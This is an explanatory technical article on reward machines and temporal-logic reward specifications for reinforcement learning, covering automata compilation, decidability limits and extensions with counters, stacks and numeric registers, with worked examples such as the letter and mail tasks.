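# Reward machines and temporal-logic rewards with counters, stacks and numeric registers

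## Reward machines, temporal-logic rewards and the checks that finite memory allows

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step of the agent's run, the machine reads the current events and outputs a number, so the reward can depend on earlier events as well as the agent's present situation. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the office", can also express such rewards, and its formulas compile into the same kind of machine. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and his colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

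A finite-state machine has a fixed amount of memory, which is enough to express sequences, choices, loops and prohibitions and makes a specification easy to analyse before training starts. However, it cannot express "deliver exactly as many coffees as there were letters", because the number of letters has no upper limit. Researchers have therefore added counters, stacks, clocks and numeric registers to the machines. Each addition lets the person writing the specification express more, but some of the analysis may no longer be possible, so the finite case is the baseline for judging what is lost.

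### Environment, events and machine

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. The environment has finitely many states, which make up the set S, and the agent chooses its actions from a finite set A. The function r gives the rewards, p gives the transition probabilities, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In state s the agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less.

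"Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current state and action. Many ordinary tasks have rewards that break this condition. Suppose an agent should bring coffee to an office and the state records only its position. Entering the office should earn a reward only if the agent has already picked up coffee, but the state s, action a and next state s′ are the same either way, so no function r(s, a, s′) can distinguish the two cases.

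A reward machine supplies the missing memory, but it reads event labels rather than raw states. The specifier chooses a set P of propositions that name the relevant events, here "coffee", "office" and "decoration" (a fragile object on the floor). A labelling function L: S × A × S → 2ᴾ maps each environment step to the set of events that occur in it. In a grid world this function is a lookup table, while on a robot it may be an image classifier. Every later guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors and concede that this is unrealistic for many real problems.

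A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state and F is a set of terminal states. The transition function δᵤ maps the current machine state and set of events to the next machine state. In the simple version, the reward function δᵣ maps a machine state and a set of events to a number. In the general version, it maps a machine state to a reward function over (s, a, s′), which the specifier needs when the reward also depends on physical details, such as a small penalty for the force that a robot applies to its joints.

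The simple version is enough for the coffee task. The machine stays in u₀ until "coffee" occurs, then moves to u₁. From u₁, the event "office" leads to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1. From either state, the event "decoration" leads to a terminal state and gives a reward of 0. All other steps give a reward of 0 and leave the machine's state unchanged.

Definitions differ slightly between papers. In *RM-VLM* (2026), for example, the labelling function depends only on the current state, the reward depends on the old and new machine states, and the machine can have accepting and rejecting states. These differences don't change what finite memory can track. A more important restriction is that the machine outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent a random reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises the model for this reason.

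### From a formula to a machine

Drawing a machine by hand works for three states and becomes error-prone for thirty. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the specifier state the condition and leave the construction to a compiler. LTL describes infinite runs, while its variant LTLf describes finite ones, which suits tasks that end. Both start from propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not" and add operators over time. In LTLf, as De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define them:

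- "next φ" is true at a step if a further step exists and φ is true there;
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that;
- "eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ";
- "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

Another operator, "weak next", differs from "next" only in being true at the last step of the run. The coffee task becomes "always not decoration, and eventually (coffee and eventually office)".

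Some formulas change meaning over finite runs. Over infinite runs, "always eventually φ" means that φ happens infinitely often, and it is the usual way to specify that an agent should patrol a location. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that over finite runs it means only that φ is true at the last step. If someone reuses the patrol formula for finite runs, the agent may ignore the location until the last step.

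Compilation aims to produce a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite-state machine that has exactly one next state for each state and input symbol and accepts a sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) gives the procedure. The procedure first builds a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which may have several possible next states for the same state and input symbol. Each NFA state is a set of obligations that the rest of the run must meet. The procedure then makes the NFA deterministic.

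Without the decorations, the task is φ = "eventually (coffee and eventually office)". At the start, the only obligation is φ. When "coffee" occurs, the obligation can stay φ or shrink to "eventually office". When "office" occurs, the shrunken obligation can disappear, leaving none. So the NFA has three states: φ, "eventually office" and the empty obligation, which accepts. The DFA tracks the set of states the NFA could be in. Of the eight possible subsets, only three arise: φ alone before the coffee, φ and "eventually office" after it, and all three states after the delivery.

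In the worst case, the nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) is exponentially larger than the temporal-logic formula, and the deterministic one (DFA) is exponentially larger than the NFA, so the DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *DeepDFA* (2026) reports that the automaton is often quite small in practice. A specifier who can phrase the task backwards from the end of the run ("the agent is at the office and had coffee at some earlier time") can avoid one of the two exponential increases. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* derives this result from a property of reversed languages.

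The last step attaches rewards. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) start from a list of pairs (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ), compile each formula to its own DFA, and run all the DFAs in parallel as one machine that gives reward rₖ whenever the run so far satisfies φₖ. If the DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the reward machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. Once the agent has delivered its coffee, "eventually (coffee and eventually office)" stays true, so the machine would give the reward again at every further step. Camacho and colleagues prevent this with an extra clause that lets the agent reach the office after the coffee only at the final step. Alechina and Logan, in their university lecture *Reward Machines*, instead end the episode with a "task completion" machine that gives a reward only on entering a terminal state, for example 1 for success and −∞ for a violation.

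LTLf is less expressive than finite-state machines. For example, no LTLf formula expresses "the run has an even number of steps", although a two-state machine can track this. De Giacomo and Vardi close the gap with LDLf, a logic that puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators and is no harder to reason about than LTLf in the worst case. Failing to write a task in LTLf therefore does not show that the task needs a counter.

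Full LTL is the other boundary, because only some of its formulas reduce to DFAs. These are the "safe" formulas, which a finite bad prefix of the run refutes, and the "co-safe" formulas, which a finite good prefix confirms. The rest need automata that read infinite runs, and translating LTL into a deterministic one is complete for doubly exponential time. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) first translates LTL into LTLf+, an extension of LTLf to infinite runs. The worst-case complexity is the same, but the compiler can shrink every intermediate DFA.

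### One product by hand

An agent that knows both the environment state s and the machine state u knows everything about the past that the reward depends on. The product of the environment and the machine therefore has pairs ⟨s, u⟩ as its states. The environment's transition probabilities are unchanged, and each environment transition determines the next machine state. An action a thus leads from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise.

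In a 5 by 5 grid without decorations, the agent moves one cell at a time and never slips. It starts in the top left corner, the coffee is in the top right corner and the office is in the bottom right. The machine has three states, "no coffee", "coffee" and "done", so there are 25 × 3 = 75 product states.

When the agent is in the cell directly above the office and has coffee, its best move is down, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, so the product state has value 1. If it has no coffee, its best move is up. It reaches the coffee in three steps and the office in four more, so the reward comes on the seventh step and, with γ = 0.9, the product state has value 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If the state is only the grid cell, the reward for stepping down can be 1 or 0, because the state doesn't record whether the agent has coffee. The product makes ⟨cell, coffee⟩ and ⟨cell, no coffee⟩ different states, each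 with a fixed reward for stepping down, so the reward is Markovian again.

The agent needs eight steps from the start, so the best achievable return is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. If the episode ends at delivery, a run can visit only 24 + 24 + 1 = 49 of the 75 states, because the agent cannot be on the coffee cell in the machine state "no coffee" or on the office cell in the state "coffee", and it can be "done" only at the office.

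The construction is older than the name "reward machine". *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) calls the result an extended MDP and describes the idea as well known. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that every policy has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. Methods that work for ordinary MDPs therefore also work on the product.

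### What a specifier can check

Because the machine is finite, a specifier can answer a series of questions about a task before any training. Below, n and m are the numbers of states in two machines, and k is the number of different event sets they read.

- *Finite product.* Pair every environment state with every machine state. The product has at most |S| × n states.
- *Reward reachability.* Treat every transition of positive probability as an edge and search the product breadth-first for one that pays the reward in question. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, give the bound for the same search in a bare automaton: at most as many rounds as there are states, and time O(n²k) in all. If the environment is an opponent and not a source of chance, the search becomes a game, which De Giacomo and Vardi solve in time linear in the number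 of states of the DFA.
- *Optimal values.* When the transition probabilities are known, value iteration repeatedly replaces the value of each product state by the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. One sweep costs at most |S|² × |A| × n operations. The sweeps converge to the optimum, and linear programming yields it exactly in polynomial time. Toro Icarte and colleagues used value iteration to compute the perfect score against which they measured their learners in the office grid.
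- *Equivalence and inclusion.* To test whether two DFAs accept the same runs, the algorithm of Hopcroft and Karp merges states that would have to be equivalent and stops with "no" when it merges an accepting state with a rejecting one. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) puts its cost at practically O(k(n + m)). For inclusion, whether every run that satisfies the first specification also satisfies the second, a search through at most n × m pairs of states looks for one in which the first accepts and the second rejects. On uncompiled LTLf formulas, implication is PSPACE-complete: the memory needed is modest, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.
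- *"And", "or" and "not".* Two DFAs running in parallel give "and" or "or", depending on which pairs count as accepting, with at most n × m states. Exchanging accepting and rejecting states gives "not" at no increase in size. The result is always another DFA, so the specifier can go on combining.
- *Minimisation.* Split the states into accepting and rejecting ones, and keep splitting any group whose members lead to different groups on the same input. What remains is the smallest equivalent DFA, in time O(kn log n) with Hopcroft's algorithm.
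- *Inference from traces.* Given recorded runs with their events and rewards, a program can search for a small machine that reproduces them. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so practical methods rely on solvers or heuristics. Those that Toro Icarte and colleagues survey all presuppose a correct labelling function.

Most of these checks need so little computation that the bottleneck is the size of the machine, not the check. Very large automata have prompted work on graphics processors. In *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025) implemented the minimisation method with the lowest theoretical running time and found that it was impractical, because a direct version needs n⁶ parallel processors, and that plain group-splitting did better.

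### Counterfactual experience

The finite machine also helps during training. The simplest way to train is to run a standard algorithm on the product. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of the future return for every product state and action, and after each step moves one estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This approach ignores the machine itself, which the agent has available.

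Toro Icarte and colleagues exploit it with "counterfactual experiences for reward machines". After a step from s to s′ under action a, the algorithm goes through every non-terminal machine state ū, looks up the reward and next state that the machine would have given from ū, and updates the estimate for ⟨s, ū⟩ as if that had happened. Suppose the agent in the grid example enters the office without coffee. It receives no reward, but the algorithm also updates the estimate for the machine state "coffee", where the same step would have earned a reward of 1. The agent therefore learns how to finish the task before it has ever picked up coffee.

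The trick is sound because the environment's move from s to s′ does not depend on the machine state, so the invented experiences occur with the correct probabilities. Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

In exchange, each step requires one update per machine state. In the office grid, training on a single task took 11.9 seconds on average instead of 2.5, and training on four tasks together took 32.1 instead of 2.9, because the algorithm loops over the machine states of all the tasks. The benefit can be far larger than this slowdown. In a simulated robot task that rewarded each lap between two points, the agent with counterfactual experience completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the same learner without it was no better than random after 30 million steps. A second task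 for the same robot gave a reward only at the end of a chain of six machine states. The counterfactual experiences in that task rarely contained a reward that the real ones lacked, and the method did not reliably help.

### Decidability and the ladder of memory

All the checks above have algorithms that halt on every input, because there are only finitely many states or pairs of states to go through. A yes-or-no question with such an algorithm is decidable. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm always halts when the answer is yes but may run for ever when the answer is no. It is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly. Some undecidable questions are semi-decidable, and the standard example is whether a given computer program ever halts. If the program does halt, running it will eventually show this, but however long it has been running, it might still halt later.

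The Chomsky hierarchy, from formal language theory, ranks tasks by the memory needed to recognise a successful sequence of events. Three of its levels matter here. The lowest contains the regular tasks, which need only a fixed, finite memory. DFAs and reward machines capture these tasks. The next level contains the context-free tasks, which a finite-state machine can recognise if it also has a stack, a pile of symbols of which it can read only the top one. The task "some letters, then equally many coffees" is context-free, because the machine can add a symbol for each letter and remove one for each coffee. The top level contains the Turing-complete machines, which can carry out any computation. Alechina and Logan note that two counters are enough to make a finite-state machine Turing-complete.

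Some checks become undecidable with less powerful memory than others. With a stack, an algorithm can still decide whether the machine accepts any sequence, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars describe the same sequences. With the full power of a Turing machine, even deciding whether a reward can ever be given amounts to solving the halting problem. A search through ever longer runs will find the reward if it is reachable, but may never stop if it isn't.

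Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by properties that regular expressions can describe. Their example of a property it cannot track is how many times the agent has reached a state, although a machine can count up to a bound fixed in advance by using one state per number. Anything more, they wrote, requires an external memory. They left this to future work and suggested that moving up the Chomsky hierarchy might be worth the effort.

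## Deciding whether a task needs unbounded memory

A task needs unbounded memory if the machine must distinguish infinitely many histories. It must distinguish two histories if some continuation would complete the task after one but not the other. For "at least three coffees", the machine has to distinguish none, one, two, and three or more, so four states are enough. For "as many coffees as letters", an agent that is five coffees behind needs a different continuation from one that is six behind. The agent can be any number of coffees behind, so no finite number of states is enough.

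The Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957 makes this an exact test. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation has the same outcome after both. A task is regular if and only if its histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, so infinitely many classes prove that no finite machine exists. When there are finitely many, the smallest DFA has one state per class, so the list of classes is already a design for the machine.

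### A task that no finite machine can express

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid in which some cells show letters. The agent must see A N times, then B once, then C N times, where N is any positive whole number.

Suppose a reward machine with n states could recognise success at this task. There are n + 1 histories of the form A, AA, AAA and so on, up to n + 1 As. That is more than the number of states, so two of them, with i and j As, leave the machine in the same state. If one B and i Cs then follow each history, the machine gives the same reward both times, because it starts from the same state and reads the same events. But only the first sequence completes the task, because i and j are different. The machine therefore gives the wrong reward for one of them. This holds for any n, so no finite reward machine works.

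The proof relies on the environment being able to produce all these histories, and the conclusion may fail if it can't. Suppose the task is "as many coffees as letters", but the agent can hold only one letter and must bring a coffee before it can pick up the next. The totals can grow without limit, but the difference between them is always 0 or 1, so two states can track it. Whoever specifies the task should therefore look for a limit on the difference as well as on the counts.

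### Counts with a limit

If N is at most 10, the machine needs eleven states before B, one for each number of As from 0 to 10. After B it needs ten more, one for each number of Cs still to come, from 10 down to 1. That makes 21 working states, plus one terminal state for success and one for failure. No smaller machine exists, because for any two of the 21 states, some continuation leads to success from only one of them. In general, a limit of M needs 2M + 1 working states, so a limit of 1,000 needs 2,001.

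A short script can generate the 2,001 states, and all the checks for finite machines still apply. On a 5 by 5 grid, the product has about 50,000 states, which is small for value iteration. Training slows down more, because counterfactual experience requires 2,001 updates for every step the agent takes. Tracking several counts at once multiplies the number of states. Two independent requirements of this kind, each with a limit of 1,000, need about four million states when their machines run in parallel.

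A task's limits are often easy to overlook. Bester and colleagues describe N as uniformly distributed over the natural numbers, but no such distribution exists, so any implementation of the task has to generate N some other way, usually with a maximum.

### A fixed episode length

Many training set-ups stop every episode after a fixed number of steps, and this alone makes the task regular. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that, for such episodes, a "finite reward automaton" can represent any reward that depends on the history of event labels and takes finitely many values. A finite reward automaton is a simple reward machine with a finite set of rewards.

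The proof gives the machine a separate state for every run and time step, which is possible because a finite environment has only finitely many runs of bounded length. Each transition can then output the correct reward for the labels seen so far. As stated, the construction does not give a deterministic machine, because two runs that begin with the same label lead to different next states. Using one state for each history of labels fixes this.

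A second theorem covers bounded rewards with infinitely many values. Rounding these values to a grid with spacing ε gives a machine whose reward is always within ε of the true one. Xu and colleagues remark that with a finite horizon only finitely many values can occur anyway, so the rounding mainly reduces their number.

The theorem guarantees that a finite machine exists, but that machine may be very large. In the letter task, each step has four possible labels: A, B, C or nothing. With episodes of 20 steps, a machine with one state per label history has about 370 billion states. The smallest machine for the same episodes has 19 working states, because N can be at most 9. Counting needs so few states because most of the history is irrelevant. If the agent instead has to walk through a series of left and right doors and then retrace its route, every route needs its own state. Routes of 20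 doors alone require 2²⁰ states, or just over a million, while a stack would hold any one of these routes as 20 symbols.

With a fixed episode length, extra memory makes specifications shorter and easier to reuse, but it doesn't make any new task expressible. Bester and colleagues note that no reward machine expresses the letter task for unlimited N, while their counting reward automata (reward machines with whole-number counters) do. But they concentrate on episodes with a maximum length H, so the same limit applies to their set-up. No counter can exceed H times the largest amount that one transition adds, so each H has an equivalent finite machine.

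In practice, the two-state machine with one counter stays the same when H rises from 100 to 10,000, whereas the unrolled machine would have to be regenerated. A check on the unrolled machine also covers only the lengths it was built for. Expressive power matters when no maximum exists, as in tasks that never end, or when the specifier wants a guarantee for every N.

### Numbers that the agent can already see

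Suppose a robot must return to its dock before its battery falls below 20 per cent. If the environment state includes the battery level, the reward depends only on the current step. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with one state can express any such reward. In a general reward machine, the reward function takes the battery level as input. In a simple reward machine, the labelling function has to supply an event such as "battery low".

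Whether a task needs unbounded memory depends on the information in the agent's state, which may be less than the simulator holds. In the letter task, the simulator has to count how often the agent has seen A, because it replaces the letter with B after N times. The agent sees only its position and the letter there, so when it stands on B it cannot tell how many As came before, and the machine has to store that count.

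A machine that can see a number's current value may also need to remember its past values. For example, "Use no more than 30 per cent of the battery between deliveries" requires the level at the last delivery, which the current reading doesn't show. If the gauge has 101 whole-number levels, 101 states can store that level. If the level is a real number, the machine needs a register. If the environment displays a count with no upper limit, a one-state machine may be enough for the reward, but the product of machine and environment is still infinite because the environment has infinitely many states.

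The first numeric reward machines used only numbers the agent could observe. In *Numeric Reward Machines*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) gave an agent the task of visiting objects in a grid in a given order, with the distance d to the next object as a numeric feature. In one version, the agent receives −d after every step, and the Boolean event "d = 0" moves the machine to its next state. The machine doesn't store the distance, so its memory stays finite.

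In the other version, the agent receives a small reward r whenever the distance decreases and a larger reward R on arrival. If there are two suitable objects in opposite corners, every step brings the agent closer to one of them, so it can keep collecting r by walking back and forth. Levina and colleagues showed that the agent still prefers the shortest path if r < R(1 − γ), because collecting r forever is worth r/(1 − γ), which is then less than R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below 0.1. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with either numeric version than with the ordinary reward machine.

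### Twenty boxes

Suppose an agent must collect 20 boxes in any order. If each box disappears when the agent collects it, every "box" event refers to a new box, and the machine needs only 21 states, one for each count from 0 to 20. If the agent must instead visit 20 offices, it might enter the same one twice, so the machine has to record which offices the agent has visited. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of visited offices, and each needs its own state. If set A contains an office that set B lacks, then visiting every office outside A completes the task for an agent that has already visited A, but not for one that has visited only B.

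A counter would not reduce the million states, because it records how many events have occurred but not which ones. A very large finite machine is therefore no evidence that the task needs unbounded memory.

Even when boxes disappear, 21 counts are enough to compute the reward, but not enough on their own to choose the best route, which depends on which boxes are left. If the agent can see the remaining boxes, the environment state already includes which of the million possible sets is left; otherwise, the machine has to keep track of the set.

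Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, studied this problem with a grid in which the agent carries boxes to a station one at a time. Their newer numeric reward machine has a variable for the number of boxes left. The machine reads one of three signals about the variable: it has decreased but is still above its goal, it has reached its goal, or neither. Because the machine reads these signals rather than the number itself, the same small state diagram works for two boxes or 20.

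Unfolding the numeric machine into an ordinary Boolean one requires every numeric variable to be discrete and have finite bounds, since there would otherwise be infinitely many states. The unfolding is necessary because the numeric machine uses the same state for several stages of the task, so a learner would keep overwriting what it had learned about the earlier ones. Unfolding brings back the exponential growth, since N boxes have 2ᴺ subsets. It also keeps some equivalent states separate. With two boxes, for example, "carrying the last box to the station" appears twice, once for each order of collection. In the experiments, the Boolean machines ran out of memory above five boxes, although six boxes have only 64 subsets.

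Levina and colleagues propose two remedies:

- An agenda reward machine labels each state with its distance from the start, the set of remaining subtasks and the current objective. States with the same label merge, so the order of the completed subtasks no longer matters. The sets themselves remain.
- A coupled reward machine also splits each "do any of these next" state into one state per subtask, and the agent counts as being in all of them at once. It can then learn one policy for reaching box 1, another for box 2 and so on, and use them whatever else remains to be done.

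For 20 boxes on a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, learning one policy for each box and one for the station takes 8,400 value estimates. A table over all sets of remaining boxes would need at least 400 million. The agent's storage can still grow exponentially with the number of boxes, because to choose the next box it keeps an estimate of the steps to the goal for every coupled state it has visited. With 20 boxes there are about ten million possible pairs of a remaining set and a next box, though each pair needs only one number instead of a whole policy.

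QCoRM, a learning algorithm for coupled reward machines, reached an optimal policy with both two and eight boxes. The hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues was fastest with two but failed with eight. On a simulated running robot that had to reach several positions in any order, QCoRM initially learned more slowly than counterfactual learning with three positions, but it was the only method to succeed with four. Its running time grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while the counterfactual and hierarchical methods' running times grew exponentially.

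Levina and colleagues prove that QCoRM keeps the optimality guarantee of tabular Q-learning. Their experiments always start the agent in the same place, which suits the method. If chance could change the best order during a run, the best way to reach a box might depend on what remained afterwards, and a single policy per box would not vary with it.

### Machines that call other machines

Reusing parts of a specification can also shorten it. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues let one reward machine call another and resume when the called machine accepts. In their crafting game, the machine for making a book calls the machines for paper and leather.

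A call stack, which records where to resume, does not always require unbounded memory. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues forbid a machine in their hierarchies to call itself, directly or through others, so each machine appears on the stack at most once and the stack has a maximum height. They prove that every such hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, which can be exponentially larger in the height of the hierarchy.

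If the lowest machine waits for one coffee and each higher machine calls the one below it twice, eleven small machines can count to 1,024, while a flat machine needs 1,024 working states. If the machines could call themselves, the stack could grow without limit and the equivalence with flat machines would fail.

Hierarchies also make it easier to learn the machine from recorded runs. On a task whose flat machine has only four states, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' program took 1.5 seconds to learn the hierarchy and 3.2 seconds to learn the flat machine. Three other methods for flat machines took between 17 and 348 seconds. The hierarchy had some advantage in this comparison because the program had already learned the lower-level machine it reused.

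### Quantifiers and arithmetic conditions

An ordinary reward machine for the task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal" needs a path for every order of the yellow checkpoints. The first-order reward machines in *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) put "all yellow" and "some blue" directly on the transitions. A buffer collects what the agent has observed since entering the current machine state, and an "all" condition becomes true once the buffer contains every object of the specified kind.

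The buffer is a list that grows with each step, but repeats make no difference, so the task only requires remembering the set of objects in it, which takes finite memory. Ardon and colleagues make the task Markovian again by adding one bit per relevant object to the agent's state. With n yellow checkpoints, the agent's state must therefore distinguish 2ⁿ subsets, even though the drawing no longer shows them.

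The shorter form still has advantages. On a task that combined "any blue", "all yellow" and a particular checkpoint, Ardon and colleagues' program learned the correct first-order machine, while a method for ordinary reward machines ran out of time. They also took a machine and its policies from a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused them on grids with four and six, where learning was much faster than from scratch. An ordinary machine refers to each checkpoint individually, so it would not fit the new grids. Levina and colleagues object that a single "all" state gives the agent no guidance on the order in which to visit the checkpoints.

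Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function instead. Transitions in their machines have conditions in linear arithmetic on the environment state, such as "x ≥ 3 and x + y < 10", so the machine can use the coordinates that a standard environment already provides. It can read infinitely many values but stores none of them. Because a machine has finitely many conditions, each either true or false at a given step, treating each condition as an event gives an ordinary reward machine with the same states. Krug and Neider prove that Q-learning still converges on the product. LTL modulo theories similarly allows arithmetic conditions in temporal formulas.

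The name "symbolic reward machine" can mislead, because Zhou and Li had already used it for a different design, in which conditions and rewards can depend on the agent's whole past run. Krug and Neider observe that a suitable reward function of that kind could determine the rewards by itself, without any machine states. A finite number of states therefore guarantees finite memory only if the conditions depend on the current step alone.

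### Counting in temporal logic

Temporal logic has a similar shorthand. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) attaches a counting condition to "until" and "eventually". In the paper's example, after process 1 requests access to a shared resource, it must eventually get it, and process 2 may get access at most five times before then. A condition can also compare a weighted sum of several counts, with positive weights, to a constant.

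Every such formula has an equivalent in plain LTL. Each time a counted event occurs, the translation subtracts its weight from the constant, and after finitely many subtractions the condition is either true or false. The result is the unrolled machine written as a formula, and it can be just as long. For the property "at some point, a occurs k times without any b in between", Laroussinie and colleagues show that plain LTL needs at least k − 1 nested operators. For k = 1,000, that means at least 999 levels of nesting, while the counting formula writes k in ten binary digits. Counting also raises the worst-case memory needed to check a finite model against a formula, from polynomial for plain LTL to exponential.

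If the conditions can also subtract one count from another, as in "letters minus coffees equals 0", the translation no longer works, because the constant can go up as well as down and may never settle. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that model checking is then undecidable, as is the question of whether any run satisfies a formula. A comparison between two counts that can both grow is therefore a warning sign for anyone writing a specification, whereas comparing a count with a fixed number is always regular.

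Some comparisons of this kind are hard to spot. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) discusses conditions such as "q eventually happens, and until then p is true at least a third of the time". This condition compares the number of steps with p to the total number of steps, and both can grow without limit, even though the only number written in it is a fixed fraction. Checking a model against such formulas is also undecidable. The paper recovers decidability for "flat" models, in which every state lies on at most one simple loop. An ordinary grid world isn't flat, because an agent can leave a cell in two directions and come back, so the cell lies on more than one loop.

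## Specifying a task with counters

The counting reward automaton of Bester and colleagues uses counters to store numbers without an upper limit, such as the number of As in the letter task. It has finitely many states and k counters, each holding a whole number that starts at 0. Its configuration is a pair ⟨u, c⟩, where u is the machine state and c lists the k counter values.

### How the machine works

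The machine never reads a counter's value directly. A zero test, Z, turns each value into 0 if it is 0 and into 1 otherwise. With two counters, the machine can therefore tell only four cases apart, however large the values are. Two functions determine each transition:

- δ(u, σ, Z(c)) gives the next state and, for each counter, a positive or negative whole number to add to it.
- λ(u, σ, Z(c)) gives the reward, either as a number or as a function of the environment step (s, a, s′).

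Here σ is either the set of events from the labelling function or ε, which marks a transition that reads no event (a silent move). Both functions need a value for every combination of state, input and zero-test result, so each extra counter doubles the number of entries. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every counter stays at 0, and Bester and colleagues prove that converting one to this form preserves the number of states and transitions.

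A counter cannot go below zero in the 2023 paper, but it can in Bester's 2024 master's thesis. If a transition then subtracts 2 from a counter at 1, the counter skips zero and goes to −1. The machine cannot detect this because the zero test gives 1 for both values. Subtracting 1 at a time, and only from a counter that isn't 0, avoids the problem under both definitions.

### The letter task, step by step

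The thesis solves the letter task (N As, one B, then N Cs) with two working states, u₀ and u₁, and one counter:

- In u₀, each A adds 1 to the counter.
- In u₀, B leads to u₁ if the counter is not 0.
- In u₁, each C subtracts 1 if the counter is not 0.
- In u₁, if the counter is 0, the machine stops and gives a reward of 1, whatever the event.

All other transitions give no reward and change neither the state nor the counter. For A, A, B, C, C, the run is:

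| Event | State before | Counter before | State after | Counter after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u₀ | 0 | u₀ | 1 | 0 |
| A | u₀ | 1 | u₀ | 2 | 0 |
| B | u₀ | 2 | u₁ | 2 | 0 |
| C | u₁ | 2 | u₁ | 1 | 0 |
| C | u₁ | 1 | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| any | u₁ | 0 | end | 0 | 1 |

The reward comes one transition late because the zero test is applied to the counter before the machine changes it. At the last C the counter is 1, which the machine cannot distinguish from 2. In the thesis's learning algorithms, the machine makes one transition per environment step, so the agent must make one more move to collect the reward. The delay multiplies the discounted reward by γ, and if the episode ends at the last C, the agent does not receive the reward at all.

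Adding a new initial state fixes the delay. The first A moves the machine from this state to u₀ and leaves the counter at 0, so the counter holds N − 1 when B arrives. B must now lead to u₁ even if the counter is 0. If the counter is 0 when a C arrives, that C is the last one, and the machine can give the reward immediately.

The machine also rewards some sequences that don't fit the task. It ignores C in u₀, so C, A, B, C earns the reward despite the initial C. If the order matters, the specifier has to add transitions to a failure state.

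### Mail, coffee and the size of the machine

Bester and colleagues' second task takes place in an office grid where the amount of mail varies between episodes. The agent must collect all the mail, make one coffee for each person with mail, and deliver everything. It fails if it breaks a decoration, or if it collects or delivers the wrong number of coffees. The machine has two counters and three working states, one each for collecting mail, making coffee and delivering.

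Two counters can track the number of coffees to make and the number of deliveries to make. Each letter adds 1 to the first counter, each coffee moves 1 from the first to the second, and each delivery subtracts 1 from the second. For three letters, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) while the agent collects them, to (0, 3) while it makes coffee, and back to (0, 0) as it delivers. If the agent makes a coffee when the first counter is 0, it has made too many, and if it starts delivering while that counter is positive, it has made too few. A single counter that went up with each letter and down with each coffee would be back at 0 when the deliveries began, so the machine would have no record of how many to expect.

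The same three states work for any amount of mail. Bester and colleagues compared the machine with ordinary reward machines as the maximum amount of mail increased. The counting machine stayed the same size, while the ordinary machines grew so quickly that the thesis plots their sizes on a logarithmic scale.

The thesis also shows that if no counter exceeds Γ, an ordinary machine can use one state for each configuration, which multiplies the number of states by (Γ + 1)ᵏ for k counters. The three working states of the mail machine become 3 × 11² = 363 for a limit of 10, and 30,603 for a limit of 100. Many of these configurations never occur, so a specifier can remove their states. But if the machine also has to count the deliveries, the coffee-making stage still needs one state for each combination of letters collected and coffees made, which is about 5,000 states for up to 100 letters.

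Bester and colleagues conclude from this formula that ordinary reward machines are always harder to specify. The proof covers only machines built in this way, not the smallest equivalent ones. If a counting machine never changes its counter, the construction adds useless copies of every state, although an ordinary machine of the original size would be enough.

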